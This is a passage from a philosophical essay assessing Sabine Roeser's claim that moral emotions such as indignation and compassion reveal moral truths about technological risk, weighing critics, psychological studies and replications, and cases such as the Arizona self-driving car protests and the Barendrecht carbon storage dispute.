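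Residents were angrier if they thought the procedure or the distribution unfair. How dangerous they thought the station was did not significantly predict their anger once the other factors were taken into account, although it did predict their fear. This is what Roeser would expect if anger concerns wrongs and fear concerns dangers. But the two emotions were hard to separate because they were strongly correlated (0.76), and perceived unfairness predicted fear as well. Three quarters of the residents felt no anger, and the factors together accounted for only 13 percent of the variation in anger.

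Huijts acknowledges that such a survey cannot establish causes. She assumes that people first judge something unfair and then become angry. If so, the residents noticed the unfairness before they felt the emotion that is supposed to reveal it. Roeser could answer that the judgment is part of the anger. Alternatively, people may have called the procedure unfair because they already disliked the station. Sandman's correlations between dread and unfairness do not settle this question either.

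Roeser and her Delft colleague Steffen Steinert also joined psychologists from Groningen in a project on emotions and values in public responses to innovation. According to the University of Groningen, the project began in July 2015, was due to run until the end of 2020, and treated emotions as a source of information about people's values. In their experiments, the psychologists varied how clean or expensive a new product was, but not whether anyone had consented to a risk. Roeser and Steinert contributed a literature review combined with ethical reflection, according to the University of Groningen's *Passion for the Art of Morally Responsible Technology Development* (2019).

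Research on public support for energy policies offers only limited evidence for Roeser's view. A team at the University of Geneva compared fifty possible predictors of this support. AlphaGalileo's *Public Support for the Energy Transition Is Driven by Emotions* reports that the best predictor was a person's general feeling about a policy, which is closer to Slovic's "affect" than to indignation. Anger ranked twelfth. Feelings clearly predict people's support for a policy, but this does not show that feelings help them see what is unfair about it.

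### Remote risks and sensitive experts

In an essay for the symposium that prompted Roeser's 2020 reply to critics, Hayenhjelm finds the comparison of emotion with vision most convincing when an observer can take in the whole situation, as when someone has left a baby outdoors in the baking sun. Risks are seldom like this, because the harm has not happened yet, the victims may be unknown or unborn, and people can react only to a description of the situation. Roeser concedes in her book that moral emotions are more fallible in complex situations.

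Hansson discusses the limits of scientific detection with an example that also illustrates the difficulty. Three chemicals each cause five extra cancers among 1,000 exposed people. The first causes a liver cancer so rare that doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukemia from 1 to 1.5 percent, and nobody can tell which patients would have been healthy without it. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 percent, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The harm is about equally bad in each case, but only the first chemical has victims whom anyone can recognize and pity.

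Roeser replies that people also feel emotions when they deliberate about complex and distant situations, and that reasoning becomes less reliable in such cases too. She adds that people who think about a risk only in the abstract may fail to understand what it would do to those affected. These points are plausible, but they do not show that emotions about remote harms are reliable. Her position is stronger on consent, because residents near the second plant know from their own experience, without having to imagine a future death, that nobody asked them.

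Hayenhjelm also doubts that emotions give much reason to include laypeople in decisions. One expert with the right emotional and rational capacities could supply the moral input, so the public would be needed only if experts neglected their own emotions. She thinks there are better reasons to include the public. A decision lacks democratic legitimacy if the people it affects have no part in it, and on some moral theories an action is right only if the people it affects could agree to it.

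Roeser accepts that a single person could in theory grasp the moral truths. In practice, she says, everyone's view is partial, and people with different stakes notice different things. She also accepts the democratic reasons for including laypeople, but says she concentrates on knowledge because others overlook it. Her argument from knowledge depends on how much experts miss, which nobody in the symposium measures. The democratic argument does not depend on this, because even a sensitive expert who notices that the residents have not consented cannot consent for them.

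### Necessary, or only important

Roeser has made both stronger and weaker claims about the role of emotion. The first of the three main claims that Hayenhjelm quotes from the book is "Moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge", which Roeser defends there by appealing to Damasio's patients. Her 2012 chapter also describes emotions as necessary for concrete moral judgments. Roeser says in her reply that the book argues only that emotions are important, but this does not fit the passages Hayenhjelm quotes.

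Elsewhere Roeser is more cautious. In the abstract of her book, she says only that moral emotions "can play an important role", and she and Steinert use almost the same words in a later chapter. Yet parts of the reply return to the stronger view that moral understanding requires emotional sensitivity, which observation and logic cannot replace. The most consistent reading is that people need emotions to fully understand particular situations but can reason about general principles without them.

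This reading fits most of what she says, but it gives emotion a smaller role in risk policy. A regulator who accepts that companies should not impose serious risks without consent, and who learns that nobody asked the residents, can conclude that the second plant is objectionable without feeling any emotion. Roeser can say that he does not fully understand what the plant means to the people beside it, but his verdict is still right.

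Steinert (2020), in *Unleashing the Constructive Potential of Emotions*, asks whether some moral intuitions might be unemotional, like mathematicians' intuitions about axioms. If they are, and they give equally good access to moral values, it is unclear why emotions should have a special place in debates about risk. Roeser answers that the comparison with axioms belongs to traditional intuitionism, and that her own view relies on the comparison with perception. But she grants that purely rational moral intuitions may exist.

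Roeser does not answer Steinert's real question of which kind of intuition is more reliable. Her best answer is that general moral beliefs grow out of particular experiences, which tend to be emotional. A child may first understand unfairness by resenting it, and later apply the idea calmly to strangers. Emotion would then be essential to learning about fairness, but adults might no longer need it each time they judge something unfair.

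### Moral realism and the anger in Arizona

Nyholm (2020), in *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, thinks that Roeser could defend her practical advice with a much simpler argument, which he also finds in her book:

1. Our emotions make clear to us what we value.
2. In ethical reasoning, we should use the full range of our values.
3. So in ethical reasoning, including reasoning about risk, we should consult our emotions.

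The argument does not require moral facts that people perceive through emotion. Nyholm cites a survey, mainly of academic philosophers, in which 56.4 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism, but he thinks few realists would accept Roeser's version. Derek Parfit, Thomas Nagel and Thomas Scanlon, for example, hold that people discover moral truths by reasoning well. Nyholm adds that saying "I perceive that this is wrong" gives an opponent no reason to change their mind.

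Roeser agrees that people can accept her views on emotion and risk without accepting her moral realism, but she thinks realism makes those views stronger. A racist may reason consistently from the belief that some people are worth less than others, and she wants to be able to say that this belief is wrong. Feeling compassion might change his mind even if argument does not.

If the owner of the second plant consults his emotions and feels no unease, he learns that he does not value the residents' consent, but Nyholm's simpler argument gives him no reason to think that he should. A realist can say that he is mistaken, but so can Parfit and Scanlon. Roeser's reply therefore supports the idea that there are moral truths but does not show that emotions perceive them. The racist who softens out of compassion has changed his mind for the better, but perhaps because compassion drew his attention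 to facts he had ignored.

Nyholm begins his essay with a real case that resembles the second plant. In December 2018, the New York Times reported that people in Arizona were throwing rocks at self-driving cars that companies were testing on public streets. Others slashed the cars' tires or waved guns at them. An experimental Uber car had earlier hit and killed an Arizonan, and the people sharing the streets with these cars had not consented to the experiment. One man, Mr. O'Polka, told the newspaper that the companies said they needed real-world examples, but that he didn't want to be "their real-world mistake".

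He could have said calmly that nobody had asked him, but someone who did not care could state the same fact. The fact alone does not show a wrong, since nobody had asked the Arizonans what color the cars should be either. Someone angry about the testing sees the missing consent as a wrong and holds the companies responsible for it. This is what Roeser means by a judgment within an emotion.

However, a calm person could also say that the companies wronged the public by testing the cars without asking, so the anger adds nothing to the content of the accusation. It may explain why people thought about consent at all, and it shows how much the matter means to them. But slashed tires alone do not show whether the attackers objected to the missing consent, feared an accident or had some other grievance. O'Polka's words are better evidence because they give his reason.

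The lack of consent does not by itself show that the companies did wrong. Learner drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and few people resent it. Someone who blames the companies would have to point to a difference, for example that almost everyone benefits from letting people learn to drive, while the companies stood to profit from tests that endangered others.

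## When emotions about risk mislead, and how Roeser would correct them

Someone who is angry that companies test self-driving cars on public streets may be right that the companies are acting unethically, but she cannot learn from her anger how often such cars hit people. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotion makes people disregard such information even when they have it.

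### Shocks, arsenic and nuclear waste

Sunstein's clearest evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to stay out of it. For some people the bad outcome was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

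| Bad outcome | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If $10 was the right price for avoiding an almost certain shock, people who weighed the shock by its probability would pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of it. They offered about seventy times as much. They also offered too much to avoid a small chance of losing $20, but only by a factor of about five. *Overreaction to fearsome risks* reports a similar result for the payment people demanded to accept a shock, which did not vary between a 1 percent chance and certainty.

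However, the comparison does not isolate emotion, because people can multiply $20 by a probability, but a shock has no obvious dollar value to multiply. In another experiment from the same paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. When people had only a 1 percent chance of getting what they chose, 70 percent preferred the kiss, compared with 35 percent when they were certain to get it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and failed to replicate the result. They found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 47 percent preferring the kiss at a 1 percent chance and 51 percent when it was certain. They did not retest the shock experiment, but their result weakens the theory behind it.

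In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The students offered an average of $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in a million. When the question described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $250 and $211. The vivid description hardly changed what students offered to remove the larger risk, but it more than tripled what they offered for the smaller one. The groups were tiny, one with only 13 students, so the results are at best suggestive.

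These studies concern fear and dread, but Sunstein and Zeckhauser criticize outrage on the same grounds, and outrage is close to the indignation that Roeser trusts. They describe a comparison by Peter Sandman and his colleagues between radiation from nuclear waste, which outsiders impose on people, and radon, a radioactive gas that enters houses from the ground. People reacted the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in a million risk, whereas the difference in probability did affect their reactions to radon. Even when the two sources were equally dangerous, people saw nuclear waste as the greater threat and were much more inclined to act against it.

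Roeser can explain part of this. If it is wrong to impose a risk on people without their consent, they have a reason to resist nuclear waste that does not apply to radon. But the lack of consent does not make the radiation more dangerous, and imposing a risk ten times as large is presumably worse. Indignation may have alerted these people to a real moral difference while making them worse at judging the size of the danger.

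Sunstein attributes only some neglect of probability to emotion. He cites a study in which people were willing to pay, on average, the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Few people have any sense of how such numbers differ, whether or not they are upset. This supports Roeser's complaint that psychologists blame emotion for errors it does not cause. Sunstein also accepts that fear usually involves thinking, and that laypeople sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. He still claims that strong emotion makes people neglect probability more. This is plausible, but the experiments behind it are less solid than those on the link between perceived risk and benefit.

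### Compassion and the number of victims

Roeser can accept the evidence for probability neglect without changing her view much, because she already leaves probabilities to science. Research on compassion is a bigger problem for her, since she relies on compassion to correct other emotions.

In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) studied how people respond to children in need. In their first two studies, the value people placed on lives correlated with their feelings, measured by self-report and bodily responses. Compassion seemed to weaken as soon as a second child was in danger. In a third study, the researchers reversed the decline by describing several lives in a more unified way. This effect of wording fits Hayenhjelm's point that people can react to a remote risk only as someone describes it to them.

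If compassion weakens as the number of victims rises, it is weakest where regulators need it most, since a technology may endanger thousands of people. This effect may not be universal, however. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, found it for non-human victims of environmental problems, but only among people who were not environmentalists. Perhaps people who have learned to care about a cause keep caring as the numbers rise, which is what Roeser would hope.

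Closely related findings have not held up. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people gave more to an identified victim than to an unidentified one, but only if there was a single victim, and that empathy drove the difference. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* reports that one of their experiments, repeated with 2,003 Americans, found no support for the effect. In 2007, Slovic and two co-authors reported that people give more to an identifiable victim than to statistical ones. Maier and colleagues found no sign of this effect in 2024, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Neither team repeated the 2014 studies, so compassion may still fade as the number of victims grows, but the evidence for this is not firm.

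Roeser has an answer even if compassion does fade. A woman who believes, as Roeser does, that all human beings have equal worth, and who notices that she cares less about two children than about one, can see that her feelings conflict with this belief. But she discovers the mistake by applying a principle and counting, because her compassion misled her. Roeser would add that the belief in equal worth itself comes from emotion.

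### Correcting emotions with facts, logic and other emotions

Ronald de Sousa thinks people should set emotion aside when they justify a decision about risk, and rely instead on explicit argument, good statistics and measured probabilities. He thinks they need emotions before that, to discover what they care about, and afterwards, to act on what they have decided. He uses nuclear power to illustrate how emotion could distort the justification. A risk calculation multiplies the harm of an accident by its probability. A frightened person may also feel that the mere possibility of an accident spoils life now, and so count the same danger twice. De Sousa allows that this might be rational, since living under a threat could be a harm in itself, but he thinks it may equally be a distortion.

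Dylan Evans, another contributor to Roeser's 2010 collection, gives emotion a similar role. He thinks a person's emotions can help her identify the dangers she associates with a technology, but she should then estimate how likely those dangers are by unemotional means. Emotions also tend to focus people's attention on a technology's harms at the expense of its benefits, or the reverse. Evans thinks counteracting this may take an emotional strategy.

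Roeser agrees with both of them about probabilities but not about moral justification. In her reply to critics, she argues that we need science to correct errors of fact, logic to correct inconsistencies, and emotional sensitivity to correct moral misjudgments.

She therefore wants people to use one emotion to examine another. For example, enthusiasm for their own inventions may bias engineers, so Roeser suggests they try to empathize with the people the technology could harm. Citizens who fear terrorism could feel compassion for the people who would suffer under xenophobic security measures. She thinks fiction can train this ability. In *Emotions, Ethics, and Risky Technologies*, another set of lecture slides, she recommends literature and film because they let people sympathize with others and broaden their perspective.

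Roeser admits that facts often fail to change an emotion, because some fears behave like phobias. She wants experts to present facts in an emotionally accessible way, and suggests that they point out a technology's benefits to people who focus on a small risk. Benefits matter in deciding whether a risk is worth taking. But in the replication by Efendic and colleagues, people who read that a technology was highly beneficial also rated it as less risky, although they had read nothing about its risks. Telling people about benefits may therefore calm them without correcting their mistake, and could just as easily calm a well-founded fear.

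### Fear of flying, disgust at clones and worried scientists

Roeser finds fear and disgust harder to judge than sympathy or indignation. Fear and disgust can alert people to something morally important, but they can also express a phobia or a prejudice. She thinks they should inform judgments to the extent that they stand up to reflection.

Accident statistics show that flying is safe, so no further emotion is needed to tell that fear of flying exaggerates the danger. The fear often remains anyway, and Roeser offers no evidence that presenting the statistics more emotionally would remove it. Sunstein points out that some people who accept the statistics still refuse to fly, partly because they do not want to endure the anxiety. Their decision can be reasonable even though their fear is inaccurate, unless they drive instead, which is much riskier.

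Disgust at human cloning is a better test of her method because the dispute is partly moral. Roeser suggests that uneasiness about clones can point to our unclear responsibilities toward them and to the worry that they might develop in unforeseen ways. These are serious concerns, but a person can be disgusted by clones without thinking about what anyone owes them, and disgust can just as easily lead people to shun a cloned child. A novel narrated by such a child might replace the disgust with sympathy, much as Roeser proposes. Most people would call that an improvement, but they would do so because they already believe the child deserves the same concern as any other.

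Roeser's example of a reasonable fear comes from a survey in which scientists worried more than the public about nanotechnology. She infers that their fear came from a rational understanding of the risks, because they knew more about the technology. She overstates the finding, since the title of the survey report, *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, limits it to some risks. Her explanation is plausible, but the scientists' knowledge is what would make their fear trustworthy. An equally frightened layperson who knew nothing about nanotechnology would give us no reason to worry.

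### How to tell whether a correction succeeded

If compassion can replace disgust, the reverse can also happen, so Roeser needs a way to tell which change is the correction. Hayenhjelm objects that Roeser has none. Roeser says that reason and other emotions should check moral emotions, but without a criterion of right and wrong, nobody can tell when a check has worked. Hayenhjelm adds that even if compassion is the right tool, Roeser's theory does not explain how we could know this.

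Roeser replies that an emotion is correct if the moral judgment in it is true, whatever anyone feels about it. This explains what a successful correction would be, but Hayenhjelm asked how anyone could recognize one. Someone who suspects that her emotion is mistaken needs another way to check whether the judgment in it is true.

Roeser's better reply is that every way of knowing has this problem. People check one observation by making others, and they can defend logic only by reasoning. Traditional intuitionists, who rely on reason for their basic moral beliefs, cannot test those beliefs independently either. Roeser concludes that people should compare their judgments with those of others who see the situation differently, and stay humble even when everyone agrees, because they may all be making the same mistake.

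De Sousa accepts a similar circle. He thinks people can't judge their emotions without relying on emotion, but that a circle can still justify beliefs if it is large and inclusive enough. People would adjust their emotions, principles and factual beliefs until they fit together. This makes the circularity less damaging, but beliefs that fit together can still be false. The members of a racist community could feel compassion only for one another, agree on every principle and hold beliefs that fit together perfectly. Meeting the people they despise might change their minds, as Roeser hopes, but they could also see their new sympathy as a weakness to overcome.

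The comparison with observation is also limited because one emotion may not be an independent check on another. When a stick in water looks bent, anyone can feel that it is straight, and touch does not depend on sight. But compassion and indignation may both depend on the same moral upbringing, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right. Hayenhjelm's objection is therefore a reason not to give compassion special authority over the emotions it is supposed to correct. It does not refute Roeser's view that emotions can provide moral knowledge, since it applies to other moral theories as well.

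Steinert has more practical reasons for doubting that compassion and empathy can do what Roeser asks of them. He cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argues that empathy can motivate cruelty, for example when people who feel a crime victim's pain want to hurt the suspect. Steinert also reports that he could not find any empirical study showing that engaging with art makes people more compassionate. He does mention a virtual-reality scenario from Stanford in which participants experience becoming homeless, which the researchers believe lastingly increases empathy for homeless people. But more empathy for one group does not necessarily lead to better decisions about everyone.

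Steinert thinks emotions are constructive only with the right support from institutions and procedures, and suggests courses in emotional sensitivity at schools or night schools. Roeser largely agrees. She accepts that art can mislead or manipulate people, and says they need several perspectives and a suitable setting to reflect on it. She would also make emotional education part of the regular curriculum. These proposals are reasonable, but they make her claim about art more modest, since the critical discussion may help people as much as the novel or film does.

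### Emotional deliberation and the dispute at Barendrecht

Roeser proposes that public debate use emotional deliberation, in which people start from their emotions about a risk and examine the concerns behind them. Her main example is a Dutch carbon capture and storage plan, meant to limit climate change by storing carbon dioxide underground at Barendrecht, a town near Rotterdam.

Experts told the residents of Barendrecht that there were no risks, and officials dismissed their concerns as emotional and irrational. In *An emotional deliberation approach to risk*, Roeser and Pesch (2016) describe a local debate where two government ministers began by telling the audience that its views did not really matter because they had already made the decision. The audience was furious, and the government eventually withdrew the plan. Roeser calls this the technocratic pitfall, in which quantitative information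 dominates and leaves no room for emotions and moral concerns.

The government then turned to the less densely populated province of Groningen. People there asked why they should accept something that others had refused, and said they did not want to be the "drain of the Netherlands". Politicians gave up the plan before a real debate had begun, saying it lacked social support. Roeser calls this the populist pitfall, because the politicians treated public opposition as fixed and did not discuss the reasons for it.

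Roeser and Pesch give eight guidelines for discussing risk better. Experts and laypeople should sit on an equal footing, for example at a round table, and members of the public should be able to respond both to the experts and to one another. Participants should treat one another with respect and talk openly about values and emotions. The organizers should explain how they will use what people say, and the outcome must not be decided in advance. A moderator should ask questions such as "What are you afraid of?" and "Under what conditions would you be less worried?"

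Suppose a resident of Barendrecht answers that she is afraid of a leak and would worry less if independent engineers monitored the site. The government could offer her that monitoring. If she answers that no safety measure would help because the ministers decided without her, she is objecting to the procedure, and more data on leaks will not address her objection. The questions can separate these concerns without assuming that her fear is accurate or that her anger is justified.

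However, the ministers' behavior would violate almost any standard of public consultation. Roeser and Pesch acknowledge that several of their guidelines already appear in existing public participation methods. They add explicit attention to emotions, but the Barendrecht case does not show how much this would have helped. An honest consultation that never mentioned emotions might also have revealed that residents found the plan unfair.

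Roeser and Pesch expect emotional deliberation to make procedures fairer, decisions morally better and people more willing to accept the outcome, but they do not report testing it. Roeser and Steinert (2023), in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, still call for more work on how policymakers could best put it into practice, and suggest citizen panels as one possibility. Steinert had earlier objected that Roeser's guidelines concern a "one-off affair" and may be hard to apply on a larger scale.

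The method might backfire. Sunstein cites studies by Slovic and others in which people became more concerned about an unlikely danger after discussing it, even when most of what they heard was apparently trustworthy reassurance. Roeser and Pesch could answer that a moderator who asks about the reasons for a fear does more than repeat that the risk is small. A trial would have to compare their method with an ordinary public meeting and measure participants' beliefs about the risk as well as their satisfaction.

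The guidelines also leave open what a government should do if people discuss their concerns thoroughly and still refuse. In Barendrecht, compassion for the residents might count against storing the gas there, while compassion for the people climate change will harm might count in favor. The residents could speak for themselves at a round table, but many of the people climate change will harm live far away or have not been born.
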